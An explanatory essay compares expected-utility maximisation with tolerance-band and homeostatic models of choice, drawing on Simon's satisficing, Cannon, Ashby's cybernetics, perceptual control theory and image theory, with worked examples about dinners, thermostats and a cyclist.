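# Choosing by tolerance bands: homeostatic models of decision making as alternatives to maximising expected utility

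## Two ways to choose: the highest score, or every variable within limits

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a machine, chooses or should choose among several options. In the standard account, the agent gives every possible outcome a number, called its utility, and takes the option with the highest utility on average. Economists and game theorists have built most of their models this way. A less familiar family of models is based on how a living body regulates its temperature. In these models, the agent monitors several quantities and, instead of maximising an overall score, acts only when one of them goes outside its tolerable limits or is about to.

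Both kinds of agent will often do the same thing, so it takes some care to say where they part.

### The highest average utility

Suppose someone offers a choice between £4 for certain and the toss of a fair coin that pays £9 on heads and nothing on tails. In pounds the toss is worth more on average, since half of £9 is £4.50. But an agent need not value money in proportion to its amount. Say that for this agent the utility of a sum is its square root, so that each further pound adds less than the one before. Then nothing has utility 0, £4 has utility 2 and £9 has utility 3. The toss has an expected utility of

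½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5,

and the agent takes the £4, because 2 is more than 1.5. With more outcomes the procedure stays the same: multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability, add up, compare the sums. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* puts it in terms of credences, the agent's own degrees of belief. The agent chooses an act that maximises the credence-weighted average of the utilities.

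The square root was an assumption. An observer cannot see utilities, only choices, and it is fair to ask what entitles anyone to write such numbers down. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic answer in the 1940s, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. In its usual modern form it rests on four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences among gambles (a certain outcome counts as a gamble with only one result):

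- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that it finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers some chance of A, with C otherwise, to the same chance of B, with C otherwise.

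If an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

Continuity is the axiom that makes measurement possible. Give £0 the utility 0 and £9 the utility 1, then offer the agent £4 for certain against a gamble for the £9, and raise the probability of winning until the agent no longer cares which it gets. If that happens at two chances in three, the utility of £4 is ⅔. (The square-root agent would stop at just that point: ⅔ × 3 = 2.)

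The theorem is about representing choices, so a utility function can describe an agent's choices correctly even if the agent does no multiplication and has no numbers in its head. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved what follows if someone has preferences of this orderly kind. Whether anyone does has to be settled by observation.

### Steady states, set points and bands

The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word *homeostasis* in the 1920s for the way living bodies keep their internal conditions steady while outside conditions change. His examples included body temperature and the water, salt, sugar and oxygen in the blood. He chose the Greek prefix for "similar" over the one for "same" because the steadiness he meant allows variation.

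When blood sugar falls too low, for example, the adrenal glands release adrenaline and the liver puts stored sugar into the blood. When it rises above roughly 180 milligrams per 100 millilitres, the kidneys start passing the excess into the urine. Each mechanism works at one end of the range, and neither requires an overall judgement of how good the present level is. Insulin and other hormones make finer adjustments between these extremes.

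People often blur the distinction between set points and tolerance bands when they talk about homeostasis. A *controlled variable* is a quantity that an agent perceives and acts to keep near a value or within limits. The agent may hold it to a *set point*, which is a single value, or within a *tolerance band*, which is a range of values that call for no correction. A heating system with a set point of 20 °C responds to any gap between 20 and the thermometer's reading, with a little heat at 19.5 and more at 17. A system with a band from 18 to 22 °C heats the room below 18, cools it above 22, and does nothing in between.

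Whether a variable has a set point or a band makes a large difference to a theory of choice. A variable's *deviation* is how far it lies from its set point or outside its band. With a set point, only one value has a deviation of zero, and an agent with one such variable can rank all outcomes by how close they come to that value. This is close to having a utility function that peaks at the set point. With a band, every value between the limits has a deviation of zero, so the variable gives the agent no reason to prefer one of them to another. Most of what is distinctive about tolerance models comes from this indifference among values within the band.

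### Simon's rule for a satisfactory option

Cannon described how bodies regulate themselves from moment to moment, but he did not offer a rule for picking one option from a list. The American social scientist Herbert Simon published such a rule in 1955, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. He wanted to replace the all-knowing chooser of economic theory with one that had only the information and powers of calculation a real organism could have.

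Simon started with a scale that rates an outcome only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. The dividing value is the seller's *aspiration level*. Simon recognised the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if both were very satisfactory prices. Part of his reply was that the seller may never face the two offers together, because offers tend to come one after another and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

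He then extended the idea to outcomes that matter in several ways at once. A person comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate, the pleasantness of the work and prestige, and have no common denominator for them. So the payoff of an outcome *s* becomes a list of values, V₁(*s*), V₂(*s*) and so on up to Vₙ(*s*), and each has its own required level, k₁, k₂, … kₙ. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, a retrospective on the article, write out the condition: an outcome is satisfactory if

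Vᵢ(*s*) ≥ kᵢ for every *i*.

The chooser first looks for outcomes that meet this condition, then for an option that can lead only to such outcomes. Simon later called this *satisficing*.

The condition does not involve adding the components together or weighing them against each other. A high salary cannot make up for a climate below the required level, and once the climate meets that level, a better one does not make the job more acceptable. Expected utility theory requires all these values to be put on one scale before the choice. Simon remarked that the classical theory "does not tolerate the incomparability of oranges and apples". Economists usually dealt with this by imposing a complete ordering on the combinations of components, but Simon doubted that the organism making the choice has the weights needed to do this.

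His levels are all minimums, whereas a tolerance band usually has a maximum too. But a maximum on a quantity is equivalent to a minimum on its negative. For example, an option that costs at most £12 has a value of at least −12 on "minus cost". A band with two limits therefore becomes two minimums in the list.

To show what work the chooser avoids, Simon compared the choice to linear programming, the mathematics of planning under constraints written as linear inequalities. A country drawing up a mobilisation plan has only so many workers and so much capacity to make steel. A plan is *feasible* if it stays within those limits, and *optimal* if it gives the highest payoff of all the feasible plans. If the planner requires only that the payoff exceed a given amount, this requirement becomes one more inequality alongside those for workers and steel. The planner can then stop at the first plan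 that satisfies them all, without finding out whether a better one exists.

Simon thought a feasible plan good enough for practical purposes, provided the planner can set the required payoff "reasonably", which is a lot to assume. For linear programs, looking for a feasible plan also reduces the arithmetic less than it seems to, since one can recast the search for the best plan as a feasibility test on a system about twice as large. The stronger argument for it is that the planner needs to know only a level for each requirement, whereas looking for the best plan requires a complete ordering of payoffs.

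In other problems the saving in calculation can be very large. Simon tried his method on two chess positions from the middle of a game. Sixteen further moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking for a clearly won position instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play. This is his own rough estimate of his method's benefit, based on two cases. As he noted, the saving also depends on the player's ability to recognise a won position on sight. In many choices outside chess, people have no such clear sign that they can stop looking.

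### Four possible dinners

Choosing a dinner illustrates both procedures. Someone comes home hungry and wants a meal that costs at most £12 and takes at most 45 minutes. It must also leave them with a fullness between 5 and 8 inclusive, on a scale from 0 (starving) to 10 (painfully full). They can eat leftovers, make a sandwich, cook a meal or order a takeaway.

In the form of Simon's rule, the payoff of a dinner is the list (fullness, −fullness, −cost, −time) and the required levels are (5, −8, −12, −45). The leftovers and the sandwich meet all four levels. The cooked meal takes five minutes too long and the takeaway costs £3 too much, so both fail, although each meets the other three levels.

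A weighted score instead combines the three variables into one number. Suppose the person gives 10 points for each unit of fullness and takes off 1 point for each pound and a tenth of a point for each minute. All four outcomes are certain, so there is nothing to average, and the expected utility of a dinner is its score. The last column of the table gives the scores of a second person, who gives money and time the same weights but gives only 5 points for each unit of fullness.

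| Dinner | Fullness | Cost | Time | Against the limits | Score at 10 points per unit of fullness | Score at 5 points per unit of fullness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftovers | 6 | £0 | 5 min | passes | 59.5 | 29.5 |
| Sandwich | 5 | £3 | 10 min | passes | 46 | 21 |
| Cooked meal | 7 | £4 | 50 min | 5 min too long | 61 | 26 |
| Takeaway | 8 | £15 | 30 min | £3 too dear | 62 | 22 |

The first scorer orders the takeaway. It leaves them two units fuller than the leftovers would, which adds 20 points, while the extra £15 and 25 minutes subtract only 17.5. A person with a firm £12 limit would never make that trade. The second scorer eats the leftovers. The choice therefore depends heavily on the weights, and it is not obvious how someone deciding what to eat would know their own.

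On the other hand the scores register something that the limits do not. The leftovers are cheaper than the sandwich, quicker and more filling. Anyone whose score goes up with fullness and down with cost and time will rank them above the sandwich, whatever the exact weights, and yet by the limits alone the two are equally acceptable. (Had the person held fullness to a set point of 6.5, the sandwich would have been 1.5 away from it and the leftovers only 0.5, so even on that one variable they would no longer be equal.)

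A utility function doesn't have to be a weighted sum. It could lower a dinner's score for fullness above 8, or subtract a hundred points for every pound beyond the twelfth. Much of the dispute between the two accounts is about how far such functions can imitate tolerance limits.

### Two questions from a forum thread

A short version of the dispute appeared on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, where SilasBarta (2010) posted *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* on 30 August 2010. The essay describes a traveller dying in the desert. A perfect predictor will rescue the traveller only if it foresees that the traveller will pay it one cent afterwards, when paying can no longer benefit the traveller. SilasBarta argued that natural selection puts creatures through similar tests, and that one can explain why people pay without supposing that they value the predictor's gain.

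A commenter called Perplexed saw no need for this, arguing that the traveller pays because breaking a promise has more disutility than paying, and that standard theory can handle the case once the utility function includes such things. Another commenter, pjeby, rejected the whole framework, writing that people do not maximise utility on any definition of the word that isn't "hideously tortured". According to pjeby, people mostly act to keep the expected value of the perceptual variables that matter to them, including their own feelings, within certain tolerances. The idea comes from perceptual control theory, a school of psychology which holds that behaviour serves to keep perceptions close to internal reference values. This standard is looser than Simon's in one respect, because Simon required every possible outcome of an option to be satisfactory, while pjeby required this only of the expected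 value.

Perplexed found the alternative plausible enough to be worth examining, and asked what the agent chooses when several options would keep all the variables within tolerance, and what it chooses when none would.

An agent with a complete ranking can always choose, because a finite set of scores has a highest one, and if two options share it the agent loses nothing by taking either. When options can only pass or fail a test against limits, the test settles the choice only if exactly one passes. In the dinner example two pass, which makes it a *tie*. If the fridge and the bread bin were empty, only the cooked meal and the takeaway would remain, and the person would face a *no-win choice*. One would take five minutes too long, the other would cost three pounds too much, and the person would have no rate of exchange between minutes and pounds. Simon wrote in 1955 that his rule guarantees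 neither that a satisfactory option exists nor that there is only one, and he proposed supplementary rules to fill both gaps. A full theory of choice based on tolerance bands needs similar rules, and its content depends heavily on which ones are used.

### How agents choose, and how they should

The commenters under SilasBarta's essay were partly arguing about different questions. Perplexed had defined utility as whatever a person's decision making maximises. Taken literally, this definition makes everyone a maximiser, including someone who only tries to keep each variable within limits, so no observation could count against the claim that people maximise. One participant objected that writing down a noun phrase does not guarantee that it names anything, citing Bertrand Russell's quip about the advantages of theft over honest toil. The same participant pointed out that von Neumann and Morgenstern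 had never tried to prove that people are maximisers. Perplexed eventually replied that the theory concerns rational decision making, not human decision making.

That reply separates two questions that people tend to confuse when they use the word "rational". The descriptive question is how people, animals or machines choose, and we answer it by watching them. pjeby's claim about tolerances was descriptive, though the thread contained no experiment that tested it directly. The normative question is how an agent ought to choose, and the evidence consists of arguments. One is that someone whose preferences run in a circle could pay repeatedly for exchanges that bring them back to where they began. According to Giarlotta and Petralia, most of the leading theorists of the late 1940s and early 1950s debated whether people do or should maximise expected utility under risk.

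One can consistently hold that people choose by tolerances and that they would do better to maximise. One can also hold that either approach can be reasonable, depending on how much effort a calculation takes. On the descriptive question, Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people can or do perform the classical computations in choices of any complexity, though he allowed that the unconscious might be a better decision-maker than the conscious mind. He claimed only the support of "casual empiricism" for his own procedures.

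He was more careful on the normative side. He distinguished the question of how an organism should behave given its limited knowledge from the question of how one might extend its abilities so that it could do better by the standard of a more complete model. The person with the four dinners may have no weights for fullness, money and time, in which case the advice to pick the highest score is of little use until somebody explains how to get them. But if they follow the advice to take anything within the limits, they may eat the sandwich, and so spend £3 and five extra minutes on a less filling meal than the one already in the fridge.

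## Choosing what to monitor and acting on deviations

The person choosing a dinner knew beforehand how filling, expensive and slow each of the four meals would be. An agent that works by feedback doesn't need such information about every option. It needs a variable it can perceive, a set point or band for that variable, and an action that moves it in a known direction. The agent acts, perceives the result and corrects itself.

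### Once round the loop

Suppose the controller in the earlier heating system, with its set point of 20 °C, makes the heater give off heat in proportion to the deviation. The heat warms the room, which changes the reading, which in turn changes the heater's output. In a working loop, all of this happens at once. The psychologist Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, remarks that such a loop has no beginning, and that people describe it from the sensor onwards only because they have to start somewhere.

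Two equations are enough to work out where the temperature settles. Call the perceived temperature *p*, the set point (or reference) *r*, and the number of degrees that the heater adds to the room *o*. The *gain*, *G*, is the number of degrees of heating per degree of deviation. The *disturbance*, *d*, stands for everything else that affects the temperature, and here it is simply the temperature the room would have without heating. Then

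*o* = *G*(*r* − *p*) and *p* = *o* + *d*.

Putting the first equation into the second gives *p* = *Gr* − *Gp* + *d*, and collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* = (*Gr* + *d*)/(1 + *G*).

On a cold day *d* might be 5. With a gain of 9 the room settles at (180 + 5)/10 = 18.5 °C. The deviation is 1.5 degrees, so the heater adds 13.5 degrees to the 5, which makes 18.5. With a gain of 99 the room settles at 19.85 °C.

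The controller does this without measuring the disturbance. It has no outdoor thermometer, and *d* does not appear in the equation for its output. Yet if the weather turns ten degrees colder, so that *d* is −5, the room cools by only one degree at a gain of 9 and by a tenth of a degree at a gain of 99. Marken uses slightly more general equations, which include multipliers for the sense organ and the environment, and also concludes that when a loop works properly, the perception stays close to the reference and the output opposes the disturbance.

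A small deviation always remains in this kind of loop, because without one the heater would give off no heat. Engineers often remove it by adding a second response that grows for as long as the deviation lasts. Another remedy is to respond to the cause of a deviation before the deviation occurs. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) gives the example of a cow. If the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But when someone blows ice-cold air past the cow, a thermometer in its brain shows its temperature rising without falling first, because its nervous system has already reacted to the cold on its skin.

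Conant and Ashby regard correction by error as a primitive method, useful mainly as a reserve, because it cannot start until something has gone slightly wrong. That seems right for causes the agent can perceive and whose effects it knows. But the heater's loop also corrects for an open window or a room full of guests, even if its designer never thought of either.

### On at 19, off at 21

Many household thermostats only switch the heating on or off. Suppose one turns it on when the temperature falls to 19 °C and off when it rises to 21 °C. At 20 °C the heating may be on or off, depending on which limit the room reached last, so the present temperature alone is not enough to predict what the thermostat will do.

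A wider band reduces how often the heating has to switch on. Suppose the room loses one degree an hour with the heating off and gains two an hour with it on. With limits of 19 and 21 degrees, the room takes two hours to cool and one hour to warm up again, so the heating comes on eight times a day. With limits of 19.9 and 20.1, a full cycle would take 18 minutes and the heating would come on 80 times a day. Frequent switching wears out equipment, and for a person or an organisation each switch also takes attention away from other things.

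A band also saves effort when disturbances cancel out. For example, a room might cool by half a degree while a window is open for five minutes, then warm up again when the sun comes out. A system that can both heat and cool, and aims at exactly 20 degrees, would spend energy correcting both changes, whereas a system with a band may correct neither.

A tolerance band makes control less precise. This room's temperature can be anywhere within a two-degree range, which is fine for reading a book but not for many chemical measurements. A band also delays the response until the variable reaches a limit, so if the radiators take a while to warm up, the room will go below 19 before it recovers. Anyone who cannot tolerate 18.5 therefore needs the heating to come on earlier.

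The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, defined stability in a way that suits such systems. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) called a system stable if, starting within some region, it never leaves that region. He noted that many thermostats settle into a small, regular oscillation and never come to rest, and he counted them as stable.

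### Powers's hierarchy of loops

The American control engineer William Powers turned the feedback loop into a theory of behaviour, which he and two colleagues published in 1960. This is the perceptual control theory that pjeby relied on in the LessWrong thread. *A perceptual control revolution?* (Mansell and Carey, 2015), an introduction by two supporters of the theory, illustrates the control of perceptions with the brightness of light. If the light is too strong, a person's pupils contract, but the person may also turn away, walk into the shade or put on sunglasses. These movements have little in common except their effect on the perceived brightness. A psychologist who recorded only the movements would see a lot of variation and might miss that the perceived brightness stays the same.

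In Powers's theory the reference lies inside the organism. Marken contrasts this with an older use of control theory, which engineers developed after the Second World War to study tasks such as flying an aeroplane. They placed the reference in the environment and treated the pilot as a device that turns an error into a movement of the controls. According to Marken, the pilot controls her own perceptions of the pitch, roll and yaw on the cockpit displays, and the aeroplane's movement is a side effect, though an extremely important one. The choice between the two descriptions makes little practical difference as long as the instruments are accurate. But if an instrument sticks, she may keep the display steady while the aeroplane banks.

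A single control loop can explain how someone keeps a needle on a mark, but not why they want it there. To explain that, Powers proposed a hierarchy in which the output of a higher loop sets the reference value for a lower one, and only the lowest loops move muscles.

A cyclist is riding to a station six kilometres away, and the train leaves in 25 minutes. The highest of three loops controls the spare time before the train leaves, with a reference of five minutes. Its output sets the reference for the middle loop, which controls perceived speed. That reference is 18 km/h, because the ride then takes 20 minutes and leaves five to spare. The middle loop's output sets the reference for the lowest loop, which controls how hard the pedals feel against the feet.

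A headwind slows the cyclist to 15 km/h. The speed loop responds by raising the reference for pedal pressure, and the lowest loop makes the leg muscles work harder until the pressure matches. The highest loop does not have to change anything unless the wind causes a noticeable delay. Halfway there, a level crossing holds the cyclist up for two minutes. At 18 km/h, the cyclist would now reach the station with only three minutes to spare. The highest loop responds to this deviation by raising the reference for speed, and riding the last three kilometres at 22.5 km/h would restore the five minutes. This loop needs no information about wind or muscles. A more relaxed cyclist might have a tolerance band in the highest loop, say two to ten minutes to spare, and would not speed up.

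The evidence for the theory is best for simple movements. Much of it comes from experiments in which people use a joystick to control a cursor while a computer pushes it about, and in which Powers tested which variable a person was controlling. For the hierarchy, Mansell and Carey cite work by Marken and others which found that people take longer to control more complex perceptions, even when they respond with the same hand movement. This fits the idea that complex perceptions belong to higher and slower loops, but it also fits almost any theory in which complex perceptions take longer to form.

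The theory becomes hard to refute towards the top of the hierarchy. If the cyclist does not hurry after the level crossing, a defender of the theory can always reply that the time in hand was not the controlled variable, or that its band was wider than it seemed. Ruling out these replies requires naming the variable and its limits before the disturbance.

### Essential variables and acquired ones

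A hierarchy of loops also doesn't fully explain where references come from, because the highest loops have nothing above them to set theirs. Ashby started instead with what an animal needs to stay alive. Shortening a man's hair from four inches to one has little effect on him, but he will soon die if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30.

Ashby called a variable *essential* if it is closely related to survival and closely linked to other such variables, so that a marked change in one eventually brings marked changes in the rest. When a rat's pulse stops, its breathing stops soon afterwards, its temperature falls to that of the room, and bacteria multiply in its tissues. His method for finding the essential variables was to start animals of one species in many different states and see which changes fade and which grow until the animal is no longer the same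 sort of thing. He was content to rank variables roughly by importance, and did not expect a sharp division between essential variables and the rest.

Ashby defined survival as a course of behaviour that takes no essential variable outside given limits, and he called behaviour adaptive if it keeps these variables within those limits. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may sniff at it, stalk it or walk into it. An experienced cat sits where its skin is comfortably warm, and moves closer as the fire dies down. He extended this to civilised life. A roof keeps the skin dry, for example, and a car's brakes limit the stress on its passengers' bones.

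Ashby's account of learning, which he demonstrated with a machine called the homeostat, depends on essential variables leaving their limits and thereby triggering internal changes. In *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, a set of lecture slides on Ashby, Di Paolo (2006) asks how a variable can be essential if it can leave its limits without the animal dying.

Part of the answer may be that one pair of limits triggers action and another marks what the animal can survive. In Ashby's figures for blood sugar, the adrenal glands respond when the concentration falls below about 0.07 per cent, while the tissues start to run short of energy below about 0.06. The first pair, the tolerance band, can therefore be narrower than the second, which gives the animal time to act before it is in danger. This does not fully answer Di Paolo, because it does not explain how an animal acquires the right narrower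 limits.

The other difficulty is that people control many things that have no obvious connection to staying alive. Ashby, making a point about learning, describes a student who is new to the compound microscope. When the object appears too far to the right, the student has to push the slide further to the right to centre it, which is the reverse of what usually works. A few days later the student does this without trouble. The object's position in the field of view has become a controlled variable, and the student has also learned which way to push. A cyclist's five minutes in hand and a cook's £12 limit are controlled variables too. People adopt such variables for a task, often because of some higher goal, and drop them afterwards.

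Some acquired variables serve essential ones in the end. The cyclist, for example, catches the train to keep a job, which pays for food. Ashby saw a difficulty in saying this of every acquired variable. He asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes, admitted that the question was not easy, and said that he was mainly concerned with simpler creatures. So his theory explains well why an animal monitors its temperature, but only partly explains why a person cares about geometry.

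### Officials and their indicators

In organisations the choice of variables is easier to observe, because somebody has to collect the figures. In *The Cybernetic Theory of Decision*, the political scientist Steinbruner (1974) argued that officials often watch a few critical variables instead of working out and comparing the consequences of their options. When a variable leaves its acceptable range, they carry out one of a small set of established responses. He aimed this argument mainly at nuclear deterrence, a policy which assumes that governments calculate outcomes before they act.

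In a preface to the 2003 edition, Steinbruner contrasted this "adaptive" logic with the "analytic" logic of calculating outcomes. He pointed to computer simulations in which simple agents with no plan produce orderly results, including one that matched the behaviour of a historical society fairly closely over a thousand years. Such a simulation shows that simple rules are enough to produce the pattern, but it is weaker evidence that the people followed those rules, since careful planners might have produced it too.

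The education researcher Birnbaum (1989), in *The cybernetic institution*, illustrated the idea with an imaginary university, Huxley College. The college wants "academic excellence", which nobody there can define or measure. One way it pursues this is by running an honours programme, which it judges by a few signs, including the entrance test scores of new students. While the scores vary within their usual range, the staff make small adjustments at most. When the scores drop too far, the programme's director tries something that has worked before, usually a recruitment technique, rather than listing every possible remedy and estimating the benefits. If the scores stay low, she tries something else, and she stops when they are back in range.

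In Simon's terms the director satisfices, and the feedback loop replaces much of the knowledge that a calculation would require, such as why a remedy works. Huxley is fictional, so its success with this method is not evidence that real colleges succeed with it, or even use it. But the example shows what an observer would look for: no response to changes inside the range, a limited search outside it, and an end to the search once the figure recovers.

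### Requisite variety

A regulator also needs enough different responses. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby observed that a stable system has to match its reactions to its displacements, as a pendulum does when it swings left after a push to the right. He later developed this idea into the *law of requisite variety* in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). The law is known by the slogan that only variety can destroy variety, where variety means the number of distinguishable possibilities.

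Suppose an unheated room would be at 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 °C, depending on the day, and each morning the owner can either leave the heating off or turn it on, which warms the room by 15 °C. If the owner turns it on only when the room would otherwise be at 0, 5 or 10 °C, the room is always at 15, 20 or 25 °C. Having two possible responses has reduced the number of possible temperatures from six to three.

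No other pair of settings could do better. With six kinds of day and two settings, at least one setting must cover three or more kinds of day, and the same setting gives a different indoor temperature on each kind. In general, if there are *D* disturbances and *R* responses, at least *D*/*R* different outcomes remain. To keep the room at 20 °C every day, the owner would need six settings, including one that cools the room by five degrees.

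Someone who is comfortable anywhere between 15 and 25 °C needs only two settings. A tolerance band therefore reduces both how often an agent has to respond and how many different responses it needs.

The counting argument depends on the assumption that a single response never gives the same result for two different disturbances. Often one does, as when a roof keeps out rain, snow and hail equally well. The law is therefore of little use until someone has worked out which disturbances need different responses. Birnbaum's advice to administrators, which includes developing a wider range of behaviour and more sensitive monitoring, is sensible to the extent that their problems need different responses.

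### Must a good regulator be a model?

Conant and Ashby went further and asked what a regulator must be like to do as well as possible. The theorem they proved is narrower than the title of their article, which people often quote as though it were the result.

It concerns the states of a system, the responses of a regulator, and the outcomes that a state and a response jointly produce, as the weather and the heater setting jointly produce a temperature. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible. They measure the variation by the entropy of the outcomes,

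H(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*),

where *p*(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z*. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the probability spreads more evenly over more outcomes.

Suppose a regulator has the lowest possible entropy, but in some state it sometimes gives one response and sometimes another, with different outcomes. Making it give the response whose outcome is already more common overall slightly more often would make the outcome probabilities more unequal and so lower the entropy. But the entropy was already as low as possible, so in any given state, all the responses that the regulator uses must lead to the same outcome. One can therefore keep a single response for each state and discard the rest without affecting the outcomes. The result is a rule, or mapping, that assigns one response to every state, which is all that the theorem means by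 a model.

This is a very weak sense of "model". The rule "turn the heating on if it would otherwise be 10 °C or colder, and off if not" maps the weather to the two heater settings. If the six kinds of day are equally common, it is also the best rule for that heater by Conant and Ashby's standard, but hardly anyone would say that the switch contains a model of the weather. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that more complicated regulators can do equally well without being models. They also remarked that "model" has so many definitions that one could make almost any claim of this kind true by choosing the right one.

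Even so, they concluded that a brain must form models of its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently. The proof does not require a model that the brain can consult to find out what will happen next, although that is what the conclusion suggests to most readers. Mansell and Carey describe a simulated baseball fielder, built by Marken, that gets into position to catch a fly ball by controlling the ball's sideways position on the retina and its velocity there. The simulation contains no physics of flying balls and does not predict the ball's path.

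The theorem is also limited for an agent with tolerance bands because its standard of success is low entropy in the outcomes. A room temperature that stays at 35 °C has zero entropy, while one that drifts between 19 and 21 °C has more, although only the second is comfortable. Conant and Ashby mention a set of acceptable outcomes as another possible standard but do not use it in the theorem. An agent that only has to stay within limits can respond differently on two occasions when the temperature is the same, as the thermostat does at 20 °C, and succeed both times.

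### Oscillation, and control of the wrong variable

A high gain can make the temperature swing more and more widely if the room responds with a delay. The steady-state formula doesn't show this because it leaves out time. Suppose the controller sets the heater once an hour and the room takes an hour to respond. With a gain of 9, the steady state was 18.5 °C. If the room is 0.1 degrees above that, the heater gives 0.9 degrees less, and an hour later the room is 0.9 degrees below the steady state. The next correction leaves it 8.1 degrees above. A real heater has a maximum output, and its output cannot fall below zero, so the swings eventually stop growing and the heater alternates between full power and off.

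The controller can avoid this by moving the heater each hour only a fraction *k* of the way to the output implied by the gain. The room's distance from its steady state is then multiplied every hour by 1 − *k*(1 + *G*), so it shrinks only if *k*(1 + *G*) is below 2. This means *k* must be less than 0.2 at a gain of 9, and less than 0.02 at a gain of 99. Marken states the general rule that a loop with higher gain must respond more slowly.

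Oscillation of this kind is easy to recognise because the variable keeps passing its set point and each correction arrives when the opposite one is already needed. A thermostat's regular cycle between 19 and 21 °C is harmless, since it stays within the limits. In Birnbaum's story, test scores took two years to recover after the college set up a programme for advanced high-school students. A director who introduced another scheme every term until the scores improved would probably end up with far more recruitment than she needed.

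Feedback can also amplify deviations. If someone fits part of a thermostat the wrong way round, warmth leads to more heating, and Ashby noted that the only limit on the temperature may then be something like the melting point of the solder. He also pointed out that two systems can each be stable alone but unstable when joined. Steinbruner's fear about the American and Russian nuclear forces is an example. Precautions that seem prudent to each side might, in a crisis, set off a war that neither intended. An inspection of either side's procedures alone could miss this danger.

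A loop that controls the wrong variable is harder to detect, because it appears to be working well. If the thermometer hangs above a radiator, the reading may stay at 20 °C while people at the other end of the room are cold. At Huxley the staff talk about their students' moral development, but nobody measures it. A change in admissions that raises test scores may also reduce the number of students from ethnic minorities. If nobody monitors that number too, the director will see only that the scores are back in range.

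The sign of this mistake is a steady reading combined with complaints from people who have other sources of information, such as former students who say the college prepared them badly for their careers. The loop cannot reveal the mistake because it responds only to its own reading, and a higher gain would only hold that reading closer to its set point. Somebody therefore has to measure the room, or the students, in another way.

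## Choosing when several options are acceptable

A thermostat with a single heater doesn't need a rule for ties because it has only one way to warm the room. But the person deciding what to eat has two acceptable dinners, the leftovers and the sandwich, and the limits give no reason to prefer either. How to choose in such cases was the first of Perplexed's two questions in the LessWrong thread, and the four answers below do not all result in the same choice.

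### The first acceptable option

Simon observed that people often examine their options one at a time, and suggested that they take the first satisfactory one they find. pjeby gave Perplexed the same answer: "Whatever occurs to us first." If the hungry person notices the bread before opening the fridge, they make a sandwich and may never think about the leftovers in the fridge.

To predict the choice, an observer therefore has to know the order of the search. A chess player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without checking for another. Simon thought that when a position contains several forced mates, it is very hard to predict which one the player will choose, because no theory predicts the order in which people examine moves. The choice is easier to predict when someone is selling a house, because the offers arrive in a definite sequence.

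The order in which offers arrive can make a large difference to the sale price. Suppose the seller will accept anything above $15,000 for the house, and gets offers of $16,000 on Monday and $25,000 on Tuesday. The house sells for $16,000. If the offers had come in the opposite order, it would have sold for $25,000. But if both arrive on the same day, the seller in the appendix to Simon's article takes the higher one. So even Simon's seller prefers more money to less among acceptable offers when comparing them requires no waiting.

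Anyone who controls the order in which options appear can use it to influence the choice. A delivery app that knows about the £12 limit could put a meal for £11.90 at the top of the screen, and a customer who stops at the first acceptable meal would never scroll down to the one for £7. The limits restrict this influence, since the £15 takeaway fails wherever it appears. If someone looked through the whole menu and took the meal with the highest score, the order could affect their choice only when meals tied for the highest score.

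### Screening, then comparing

Another way to deal with the tie is to apply a second test to the options that pass the first. The psychologist Lee Roy Beach and the management scholar Terence Mitchell built this into *image theory* in the 1980s. The "images" are a person's principles, goals and plans, which supply the standards for judging an option. *Broadening the Definition of Decision Making*, a summary of the theory and its tests, criticises decision research for dealing almost entirely with choosing the best option from a set and largely ignoring how the options got into the set.

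According to the theory, people first screen options with a *compatibility test*. They count the standards that an option violates, giving more weight to the important ones, and reject the option if the total is above some threshold. If *vᵢ* is 1 when the option violates standard *i* and 0 when it does not, and *wᵢ* is the weight of that standard, they reject the option when

Σ *wᵢvᵢ* > the rejection threshold.

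The sum leaves out good features, so they cannot make up for bad ones. If only one option remains, the person takes it. If several remain, the person compares them with a *profitability test*, which can range from checking one important feature to working out expected utilities.

With equal weights and a threshold of zero, the compatibility test is the same as Simon's rule, and only the leftovers and the sandwich pass. The leftovers are better than the sandwich on cost, time and fullness, so the person chooses them whichever of these the second test uses. If the person is willing to overlook one violation, the cooked meal and the takeaway also pass, since each breaks only one limit, and the person orders the takeaway if the second test is fullness. Counting violations also ignores their size, so a takeaway for £150 would pass as easily as the one for £15.

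Beach, Smith and colleagues (1988), in *Image theory*, examined whether a simple counting rule of this kind is enough to describe how people screen. In an experiment that Beach and Eric Strom published in 1989, participants played job seekers and screened jobs by their features. They tended to reject a job after about four violations of the job seeker's standards, and features that met the standards did little to prevent rejection. This threshold is much looser than Simon's, which allows no violations. It probably varies with the number of features and the seriousness of each violation.

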